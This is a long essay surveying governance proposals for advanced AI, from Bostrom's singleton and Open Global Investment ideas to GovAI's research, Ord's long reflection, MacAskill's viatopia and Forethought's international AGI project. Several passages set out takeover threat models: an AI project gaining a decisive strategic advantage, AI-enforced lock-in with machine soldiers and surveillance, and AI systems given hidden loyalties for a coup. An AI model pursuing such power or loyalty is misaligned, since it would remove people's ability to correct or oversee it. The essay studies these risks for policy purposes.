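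Bostrom noted that if a laboratory can publish freely at first and stop later, its openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits. OpenAI's history supports this point, since in 2023 it withheld the design of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

### Advice for people who disagree about politics

Bostrom next worked with Allan Dafoe and their colleague Carrick Flynn on what governments should want if superintelligence were coming. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), they asked how people with very different views should each adjust those views, without defending any particular political theory. They compared the result to a vector field, in which every point on a map has an arrow showing which way to move from there.

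If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Even a government that cared very little about poverty could then end it with almost no sacrifice, so the important thing would be that powerful actors care at least slightly. Bostrom and colleagues called this slight concern "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

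They listed twelve such desiderata, one of which is that wealth and power should not become more concentrated than necessary. The one closest to singleton theory is "conditional stabilization", which holds that if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, someone should be able to prevent it in time. This might require a feasible option to establish a singleton, watch the whole world intensively or suppress dangerous knowledge.

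Bostrom and colleagues did not choose a world order, but keeping open the option of establishing a singleton is a less neutral desideratum than their method suggests. Someone has to hold that option, and they could use it when there is no emergency. A surveillance system on standby poses much the same problem. Caplan would probably want policy to move in the opposite direction.

They were more careful about consent than Bostrom had been in 2014, when he imagined a leader disarming other countries by propaganda. They wrote that if a "super-persuader" could convince almost anyone of almost anything, consent would no longer be enough to make a deal acceptable. People might need their own AI adviser before their agreement counted.

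### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe wanted political scientists, economists and lawyers to work on these problems. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) began with a laboratory that expects to develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in lie detection, cyber operations or AI research. He asked what the laboratory, governments and everyone else would need to know by then.

Dafoe named four possible catastrophes: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI that does not share human values, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they care about. All four had appeared in Bostrom's work, but Dafoe broke them into questions that researchers could try to answer, such as whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only just ahead, when a state would take over its AI companies, and how one country could check that another was keeping an agreement.

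Dafoe sorted the questions into three groups and compared them to parts of building a city. Research on the "technical landscape" is like finding out the price and strength of steel, "AI politics" is like the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses, and "ideal governance" is like the master plan.

To end a race, he considered four kinds of international agency, each stronger than the one before:

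- one that sets safety standards;
- one that also checks compliance and authorises countries to punish violators, somewhat like the World Trade Organization;
- one that can enforce the rules itself;
- one that develops the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it, as the Baruch plan's authority would have had with atomic energy.

Dafoe thought the standards agency was almost certainly worth pursuing. The monopoly would come closest to a singleton, and some later plans for an international AGI project resemble it. He asked which arrangements would stabilise the world while infringing least on people's freedom, but left open whether countries could manage this by cooperating or would have to concentrate power.

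He expected agreements to be easier when violations can be detected quickly and cheating takes a long time to produce an advantage. AI met neither condition well, but he took some comfort from the fairly cooperative relationship between China and the West. That reason for comfort did not last, since the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022.

In 2018 the institute's AI governance researchers were calling themselves the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Allan Dafoe said there were almost a dozen of them in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) lists Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders.

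### Surveys and computer chips

Some of the group's early empirical work consisted of surveys. Katja Grace, Dafoe and others wrote to every researcher who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of 1,634 replied. Together they gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked a nearly identical question, about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Dafoe warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable.

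In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. They found that 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that robots and AI require careful management. About half expressed confidence in the American military, which was one of the developers they trusted most. The survey is therefore good evidence that Americans wanted someone to manage AI, but not that they wanted an international body to do it.

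Research on computing power bore more directly on Dafoe's question about checking agreements. In 2024 a large group including Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI argued that chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find and count. Governments can also deny chips to a violator, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

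If this is right, training a leading AI model is more like enriching uranium than Bostrom's easy bomb. Inspectors would need to watch some data centres, but people would not have to wear freedom tags. Inspectors might not need to learn how good a rival's AI is, which was the dangerous knowledge in the race model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check the snapshots against the developer's records, without publishing the model or its data.

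Counting chips works less well over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's model in two years with an eighth of the computing power. A fixed computing-power threshold also covers more models over time. GovAI researchers forecast in 2025 that roughly 100 to 300 models would exceed the European Union's threshold by the end of 2028. Chips therefore offer a way to verify an agreement about the most advanced systems for some years, but probably not a permanent defence against everyone else.

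### After Oxford

Dafoe moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2021. GovAI left the university and relaunched as a nonprofit, partly for greater flexibility, so it survived when the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025, finished the year with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million, almost twice as much as in 2024.

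People from the group now help write and apply AI rules. Anderljung, as a vice-chair, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Jade Leung, whom Dafoe thanked in his agenda, became the British prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute.

GovAI's board includes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on OpenAI's nonprofit board when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had full legal authority over the company, so his return is a reason to doubt that a formal rule would restrain a powerful developer.

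In 2025, GovAI researchers studied a situation very like the race model. They raised concerns about clauses in some AI companies' safety policies that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. A company can reasonably say that its own restraint achieves little once such a model has been released, but if every company has the same clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

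Luca Righetti, also at GovAI, estimated how much AI might increase the danger from lone attackers. He supposed that it enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by one person might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is more than 800 times higher. Six specialists and five expert forecasters gave similar middle estimates, but with great uncertainty.

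Experts have also underestimated the pace of change. In another study that GovAI describes, AI models had already passed biological capability thresholds that the experts had expected them to reach only after 2030.

This research kept singleton theory's concerns about races, verification and the danger of concentrated power, but largely dropped the question of what should stand at the top of the world order. Dafoe had called ideal governance the least developed part of his agenda, and none of GovAI's main lines of research in 2025 was about a world authority. Some were about economics, including one which found that data centres cost about the same to build in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States.

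The narrower focus is understandable, because a company or a ministry can use advice on audits, whereas no one is in a position to set up a world government. The research is also useful regardless of one's view of singletons. But better company policies will not end a race between great powers if ending it requires a higher authority to enforce the rules.

For 2026, GovAI planned to study how states use AI, including for military purposes, and what happens when AI automates AI research. It has since published work on an intelligence explosion that would compress years of progress into months, much like the moderate takeoff in *Superintelligence*.

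## Oxford philosophers on lock-in and the long reflection

Most of the AI governance researchers set aside the question of what should hold the highest authority in the world. Others in and around Oxford kept working on it, though they did not all agree with Bostrom or with one another. They worried about lock-in, in which institutions or values become so entrenched that they last indefinitely and nobody can correct them. A world authority could prevent a dictator or a reckless company from causing lock-in, but it could also cause lock-in itself.

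### World government as remedy and risk

The LessWrong post *Singleton* argues that a world government would reduce most of the large existential risks. It would make nuclear war less likely and rules for synthetic biology and AI at least conceivable. The exception is the risk of a stable tyranny with future surveillance technology, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Whether to favour centralisation therefore depends on how likely that tyranny is. The post's author hoped to recruit social scientists to "the FHI/Less Wrong community" (FHI is the Future of Humanity Institute).

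The author called a world regime "acceptable" if it was at least as good as any developed democracy of the day. The standard is modest, but it lets people with very different politics discuss the same probability.

Good enough surveillance would prevent popular revolutions, so to estimate that probability the author looked at regimes that changed without one, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin or Britain in the nineteenth century. The author concluded from an informal survey that dictatorships are not very stable, and that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent change.

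But nearly all of these regimes had neighbours. The author could not tell whether Britain, without revolutionary France nearby, would have become democratic faster or not at all. Isolated societies are a closer match, and the author suggested Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. This example is not very reassuring, because the shoguns ruled for about 265 years and fell only after an American fleet arrived. No large, isolated, modern democracy has ever existed to study.

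The author also advised against arguing about improvements such as letting citizens watch the government. Suppose a world government would cut other existential risks by ten percentage points. If its own risk of tyranny is 7% without transparency and 4% with it, the government is worth having either way. Transparency changes the decision only if one figure is above 10% and the other below. A reader objected that transparency still matters to anyone who goes ahead with a world government, and in this example it would reduce the risk of tyranny by three percentage points.

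Another reader doubted that unification would help, because wars between states might become civil wars. The author replied that many countries manage their forests well, while fishing fleets from many countries have devastated the oceans. A third reader pointed out that a government can divide a forest into plots but can't divide a shoal of fish. A fairer test would compare international fisheries with those inside one country.

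### Ord on existential security

Toby Ord proposed a strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). It has three phases: reaching "existential security", holding a "long reflection" and then achieving humanity's potential. He defined existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". (Sears used the same term for a kind of security policy.)

The second half of the definition matters because small risks add up. *What is existential security?*, an EA Forum post that quotes the book at length, gives Ord's example. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the risks would add up to only about 10%, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The post adds that a constant risk would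 also do if it were tiny, such as one in 100 trillion per year, which comes to about 1% over a trillion years.

Like Bostrom, Ord counted an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. He distinguished three kinds of dystopia. In one, nobody wants the world they live in, but competition or population growth keeps it in place. In another, a small group forces it on everyone else. In the third, most people want it but are mistaken, perhaps because they never recognise some terrible injustice. A world authority could end the competition behind the first kind, but it would make the second easier to impose. Elections might not prevent the third, because most people would support it.

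The 10% limit therefore has to cover the risk of tyranny along with every other risk. Caplan's guess of a 25% risk of lasting totalitarianism under a single world state would exceed that limit by itself.

Ord did not ask for such a state, but in the book he imagined a constitution for humanity that would make protecting the future a paramount duty and provide money and means of enforcement. He thought this could stop well short of world government. He developed the idea in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), written for the United Nations. The institution would need excellent forecasters, the trust of many nations and the ability to coordinate countries that would bear unequal burdens. It would also require "sacrifices in sovereignty", which Ord thought countries were not yet ready to make. He expected that a new global crisis might have the effect Thiel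 fears and change their minds, as the Second World War had before the United Nations was founded.

The editors who reposted Ord's text as *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* objected that national elites cannot supply trust, which has to grow from communities upwards. They may be right about trust, but communities cannot easily stop a government that refuses to cooperate.

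Ord's immediate proposals were much smaller. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, yet the British report he helped write in 2021 mainly recommended that governments appoint "chief risk officers", according to Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021). The report also suggested that countries set aside a share of GDP to prepare for extreme risks.

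### The long reflection

Ord thought humanity would have no need to hurry once it was safe. He and MacAskill proposed a long reflection, possibly lasting centuries, in which people would work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible.

The case for waiting is that a mistake could last for billions of years, while a delay loses very little. Ord estimated that the expansion of space puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range each year. A thousand years of reflection would therefore lose about one part in five million, which would be worthwhile if it improved the value of the future by even a thousandth of one per cent.

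This calculation leaves out the people alive during the reflection, who may want things that the reflection postpones. It also assumes that existential security lasts throughout. Reflection is not worthwhile if the authority that keeps everyone safe becomes a tyranny in the meantime.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

Every past tyranny has ended, which makes a permanent one easy to doubt. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called lock-in a weak point of his own argument about AI. He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. In 2022 Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argued much more fully that lock-in is possible in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden did most of his work on it at the Future of Humanity Institute.

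They assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution could then make itself last as follows:

1. It stores its aims in AI minds that understand them in detail. Laws leave gaps, but the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it about any new case.
2. It keeps copies in many places and repairs damaged ones by comparing them with the rest.
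3. It gives every essential job, including those in the army, to AI systems that share its aims. It tests them often and resets them to an earlier state if they begin to change.
4. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Keeping several copies of a record protects it because independent errors rarely coincide. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage before the next check, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

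Finnveden and his co-authors also explained why earlier regimes fell. Foreigners invaded them or set a tempting example, their leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or their own soldiers rebelled. A world institution with machine soldiers would not face these dangers in their usual form. The death of leaders may matter less than Caplan thought, since Sandberg's analysis suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

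Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might last for ever if surveillance and mind control became good enough. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* would not need mind control because it would not depend on people's support, so they could probably think and say what they liked.

It could even afford one AI guard per person. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. The price of computing had been falling by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the annual cost would reach the $140 in Bostrom's example within about 11 to 36 years.

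The third step is the weakest. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the aims its makers intend, and that its aims might drift as it learns. They suggested letting many slightly different systems vote on hard decisions. But if the systems come from the same original, they may all drift in the same direction, and the majority will then be wrong. An institution without rivals would have extra time to test its machines, which would help, and it could forbid better ones. It could also stop philosophical inquiry altogether if new ideas threatened its values.

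They thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They said much less about whether anyone would create such a society. Their claim also depends on an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance", which is close to a singleton. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel defined lock-in as what happens when an AGI singleton has stable values.

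### MacAskill's morally exploratory world

William MacAskill gave more weight than Ord to keeping societies different from one another. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compared history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools, and used ancient China to show how quickly an open contest between values can end. Many schools of thought competed there until the Qin state conquered its rivals in 221 BC and suppressed most of the schools. The Qin soon fell, but the Han dynasty later adopted Confucianism, which remained the official doctrine for most of the next two thousand years.

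Confucianism eventually lost its position, partly under pressure from foreign powers. AGI and a united world could remove that source of change, so MacAskill wanted to delay events that might settle the world's values, including the formation of a world government.

Meanwhile he wanted a "morally exploratory world", in which many societies try different ways of living and people can move between them. He hoped that people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out. However, people choose a country for many reasons. Roughly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and most came for work, not because they admire its political system. Free movement may therefore favour rich societies more reliably than good ones.

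MacAskill later left Oxford for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a 2025 series that began with *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he argued that longtermists had focused too much on extinction. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes his calculation that raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving. The figures imply an 80% chance of survival, since an 80% chance of a future at 12.5% of its potential has the same expected value as a certain future at 10%.

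He and Fin Moorhouse thought most surviving futures might fall far short of what was possible, because a future's value could depend on many factors multiplied together. If a society gets each of ten factors 90% right, it achieves only about 35% of the possible value. Multiplying the factors is a strong assumption. If they were added instead, the same society would achieve 90%.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposed aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate society that is well placed to achieve a future close to the best possible, even though it may not know what its ideal is. He preferred this to designing a utopia, because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also thought that solving urgent problems one at a time would be inadequate when AI creates many huge problems at once. The long reflection is one version of a viatopia.

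The newsletter edition, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of reaching 0 would qualify, because its expected value is 54, but a society certain to reach 45 would not.

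MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very little catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and debate in which better arguments win. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

### The lock-in paradox

That last requirement is hard to reconcile with keeping options open. If one country can conquer the rest, the exploration ends, and if one company can claim most of space first, it may decide the outcome for everyone else. Somebody must be able to stop both for as long as the danger lasts. In his book, MacAskill calls this a "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

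His solution was to fix as little as possible, and mainly to protect the conditions for disagreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* applies similar caution to an international AGI project, proposing that the arrangement be explicitly temporary. Ord relied on amendment, noting that national constitutions can last for hundreds of years and still let later generations change the rules. Finnveden and his co-authors described an institution that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. It would use machines to enforce democracy as rigidly as another institution might use them to enforce a religion.

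These solutions all depend on how hard it is to change the fixed part. Suppose ten blocs of countries vote on amendments, and each bloc independently has a 20% chance of supporting a bad amendment and an 80% chance of supporting a good one.

| Votes needed | A bad amendment passes | A good amendment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 97% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.0004% | 38% |

The lower threshold seems better only if the constitution doesn't have to last long. After a hundred attempts, there is about a 47% chance that at least one bad amendment has passed, and that amendment might abolish voting. The higher threshold almost eliminates this danger but blocks most improvements. A sensible constitution might require nine votes to weaken elections or the right to leave, and six for everything else. A court would still have to decide which rule applies to a disputed amendment, which would give people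 a reason to try to control it.

### The liberal objection

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued that longtermists were looking for new institutions when the existing ones would do. They defended markets under democratic government as the best system, even for a civilization of humans and AIs spread across many planets. They compared longtermists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry could push down wages and concentrate wealth. Marx predicted a crisis, but democracies responded with welfare states and wages rose.

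Goldstein and Salib's most relevant argument is that elections let voters correct mistakes without knowing which policy is best. When voters notice that things are going badly, they can remove the people in charge, who leave peacefully because they may win again later. Goldstein and Salib thought this would become more valuable in the far future, when policies will be harder to judge and rulers may live much longer.

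They also doubted the starting point of *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution. No institution has ever been dominant in the paper's sense, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent one from becoming so. They saw no obvious reason why groups with different values would agree to create such an institution. Even if values did become fixed, they argued, markets could still serve people well, because trade benefits selfish people too. They conceded that this is less comforting if a good life requires more than getting what one wants.

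Goldstein and Salib called viatopia and the long reflection "faint-hearted" liberalism, meaning that they sound liberal but may not be in practice. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best possible. Democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup's expected value is only 10%, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia.

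MacAskill has a reasonable answer to this. His definition describes a destination, and accepting it does not commit anyone to maximising the chance of getting there whatever the consequences. He also counts the whole history of a society as part of its outcome, so someone who thinks a dictator's takeover spoils whatever follows can rule out the coup. But someone who compares expected values will reject the coup without using the 50% threshold, so it is unclear what the threshold adds.

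The objection to the long reflection is more serious. An economy growing 3% a year becomes about 370 times larger in two hundred years. Society would be transformed long before it had finished deciding what to become, unless somebody stopped the growth. Goldstein and Salib asked how a long reflection without such a stop would differ from the debate that liberal societies have had for centuries. A superintelligent AI might do the thinking in an hour, but then people would either have to obey its conclusions, which is illiberal, or remain free to ignore them.

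Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, give a further reason to doubt that a democracy would accept a halt to growth. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist case for preventing catastrophe, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports spending much more on prevention. Two centuries without growth would almost certainly fail a cost-benefit test.

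### Mistakes that voters cannot reverse

The best reply to Goldstein and Salib is that elections correct only mistakes that leave the voters in charge. If voters reverse nineteen of the twenty bad decisions a government makes in a century, that is an excellent record for tax policy, but it helps very little when the twentieth decision gives someone permanent control of an army of loyal machines.

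History is less reassuring here than they suggest. Germany was a democracy when the Nazis came to power, and foreign armies had to remove them. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* describes a newer danger, in which someone gives AI systems a hidden loyalty and later uses them to stage a coup. Such a coup would not require rival groups to agree. Goldstein and Salib answered that AI systems might have aims of their own and bargain with the ruler, but such bargaining restrains a ruler only if the systems are not fully loyal.

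Goldstein and Salib's treatment of space has a similar gap. MacAskill worried that whoever reached its resources first might keep them indefinitely. They replied that early fortunes do not last, citing Standard Oil, which no longer dominates the oil market. But the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and a company operating around another star might be beyond any government's reach.

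A supporter of the long reflection can therefore narrow the proposal. MacAskill wanted people to reflect before "irreversible actions like locking in values or spreading across the stars", and most economic growth involves neither. Governments could let people trade, invent and argue as before, while postponing a short list of acts that nobody could undo. A ban on settling other stars would hardly affect people alive today. MacAskill also now thinks the reflection might be short, because superintelligence could do much of the work. Ten years of 3% growth would make the economy only a third larger. But if AI doubled output every year, the economy would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, and the problem of stopping growth would return.

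Goldstein and Salib would also entrench some rules. They saw that anyone who could copy AI voters cheaply could buy an election, so they considered limiting the AIs' share of the vote, restricting their reproduction or giving new AIs "basic liberal values". They expected many such rules to need constitutional protection from ordinary majorities. Installing values in every new AI would clearly be value lock-in, even if the values were good. The two sides are therefore closer than the title *Liberalism Forever* suggests, and disagree mostly about how many decisions to shield from ordinary politics.

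The narrower reflection still needs enforcement everywhere, because a single expedition could break the ban. Hanson expected a world government to forbid settlement of the stars to protect its power, and a government that forbade it for the sake of reflection would soon have the same motive to keep the ban. A fixed end date would limit that danger, but countries might spend the last years preparing to race one another. They would have less reason to do so if they agreed beforehand how to divide what lies outside the solar system.

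## Rival plans for who should control advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

An agreement about other stars would mean little if one company or government had already used advanced AI to take over the Earth. Bostrom and MacAskill have each proposed a way to prevent this. Both plans concern AGI, which here means AI that matches people across most tasks. Bostrom would let companies build it and let investors everywhere buy their shares, while MacAskill would have a group of governments led by the United States build it. Both call their conclusions tentative and intend the arrangements to be temporary.

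### A company anyone can invest in

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. His fullest example has a single American firm, "AGI Corp", which would work roughly like this:

- Individuals, pension funds and governments around the world can buy shares. Even America's rivals can invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
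- Some shares carry more votes than others. Anyone can buy a share with one vote, but shares with ten or 1,000 votes might go only to founders, or to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI.
- The American government sets safety standards and can block a product or halt development. It might also help AGI Corp to get ahead, for instance by restricting its competitors' access to chips.
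- The government promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. The company puts some of its data centres abroad, so that seizing it would be harder.

Bostrom prefers companies partly because courts and investors already know how property rights work, whereas nobody has tested an institution invented for AGI. He also expects wide ownership to protect the company from confiscation, because politicians and foreign governments who own shares would lose money and so have a reason to resist. Multinationals similarly bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build an expensive plant in a country with unreliable courts.

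Shares could also give a rival country a reason not to race. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 and the rival has a 30% chance of winning if it races. Without shares, it gets nothing by staying out, so it races however dangerous that is. If it owns 20% of the leading company, it gets 20 by staying out and an average of 44 by racing, provided there is no disaster. It will then stay out only if racing brings more than about a 55% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. This fits Bostrom's modest claim that foreign shareholding would reduce the urge to race "at the margins", and might tip the balance if the danger became overwhelmingly clear.

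He writes that the status quo "already roughly approximates" his model. In June 2025 anyone could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and the leading designer of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, but large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake. Much of his advice therefore concerns what to avoid, above all nationalisation. The single-company version would be a much bigger change, because a government would have to merge or suppress AGI Corp's competitors.

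### Who would hold the votes

Bostrom argues that his plan is fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake.

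The comparison assumes that people would own AGI companies in the same proportions as they own other shares. Founders and early investors hold large stakes in AI companies, so the true figure may be worse. The comparison also leaves out unequal voting rights. If founders held 1% of AGI Corp as shares with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would control 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But he also suggests persuading founders to sell to the public by offering special share classes that let them keep control, and many founders would probably insist on these.

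He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under a national project or a privately held company. He says governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services in many countries.

This is a good answer to supporters of nationalisation, but a weaker one to people who object to the risk itself. Everyone would be exposed to a disaster, but those with the most votes would gain the most from pressing ahead. Some of them started the race, and anyone who thinks that made a catastrophe more likely will find it hard to accept rewarding them with a fortune that governments have promised not to confiscate. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wanted companies to give humanity their profits above a very high ceiling. Under this plan, shareholders keep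 what is left after ordinary taxes, though he hopes charities will own a significant share of the company.

The promise not to confiscate is also hard to make credible, because the government that enforces property law is the one most able to break that promise. Bostrom suggests giving other countries cryptographic keys to the data centres. For example, twelve countries might each send a regular signal, and the machines would stop unless at least five signals arrived. Any eight countries, but no fewer, could halt the company by withholding their signals. The mechanism would have to be built deep into the chips, because a government willing to seize a data centre would try to remove it first.

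### A project that turns into a government

MacAskill's plan belongs to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), seven papers and notes about building AGI through a collaboration between governments. Forethought calls most of them work in progress and does not plan to take them further. In the note on world government, published that January, Forethought argues that the first AGI project might become one without anyone having intended it:

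1. If the project can make AGI do what it wants, it must decide whose instructions the AGI will follow. The most obvious answer is the project's own board.
2. If AI then improves fast enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
3. The project could use this to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army or disarm every other power without bloodshed. It would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination.
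4. The project might give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so.

The argument holds only if progress is very fast, continues for a long time and happens mostly inside one project, and if nobody intervenes in time. Forethought claims only that the evidence cannot rule out this combination.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. A single country's project might have to share its models if other countries threatened war or cut off the supply of chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the makers of that equipment would be harder to resist.

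Forethought favours a coalition, even though that is the kind of project most likely to become a world government. This can still be sensible. For example, if a coalition raised the chance of a world government from 20% to 30%, but reduced the chance that such a government would be a dictatorship from 50% to 10%, the overall chance of a world dictatorship would fall from 10% to 3%. But if it reduced the 50% only to 40%, the overall chance would rise to 12%.

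Forethought says the features it favours are desirable only to the extent that one takes this scenario seriously, and not necessarily all things considered. It argues that governments should lead the project because corporate boards were never designed to hold political power, and a chief executive with AGI could start ignoring the board. It also argues that several governments should take part, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian, and that the arrangement should be temporary, because people will be better at designing a permanent one once they have AGI to advise them.

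Each country's votes should be fixed because digital minds could multiply quickly. If votes were proportional to population, a country with a tenth of the world's people could gain a majority in just over three years by doubling its population every year while the rest of the world's stayed the same. Votes should also be weighted, since giving every country one vote would give a citizen of a small country at least a hundred times as much voting power as an American.

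The most controversial feature is that only democracies would govern the project. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31%. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens gains eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only about one more. Counting this way makes the step from one ruler to ten as important as the step from 800 million people to eight billion, and the billions left out would probably disagree with that.

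### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the money and technology to build the network alone. It chose to work with partners, in part to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

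Votes in Intelsat depended on each member's expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. By 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

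Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes as founders the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four important suppliers to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill, who also posted the plan as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would ban other frontier training on their territory unless the project approved it.

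The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that agree not to compete would receive 10%, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to release a model and whose interests it must serve, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Suppose the eight smaller founders divide their 15% equally and other countries hold, and can vote, all of the remaining 33%.

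| In favour | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five founders | 61% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| The same six and others with 6% | 67% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |

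The United States could therefore run the project day to day and veto anything, but it would need allies for the most important decisions. MacAskill hopes this would be enough to attract the Americans while preventing an American dictatorship.

The details could easily defeat that purpose. Companies could buy equity but would have no votes. If they bought 22% of the equity and their shares didn't count toward the voting total, America's 52% would give it two-thirds of the votes. The only check on major decisions would then be the requirement for the founders' separate approval, which the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits. The treaty would need to include that requirement and say how to count non-voting shares.

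Intelsat is also a less encouraging precedent for ending the arrangement than for starting it. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate and gave up its majority in a satellite network. MacAskill's draft requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. A government with a majority stake in superintelligence would have far more to lose by keeping such a promise, and its partners would have much less power to make it do so.

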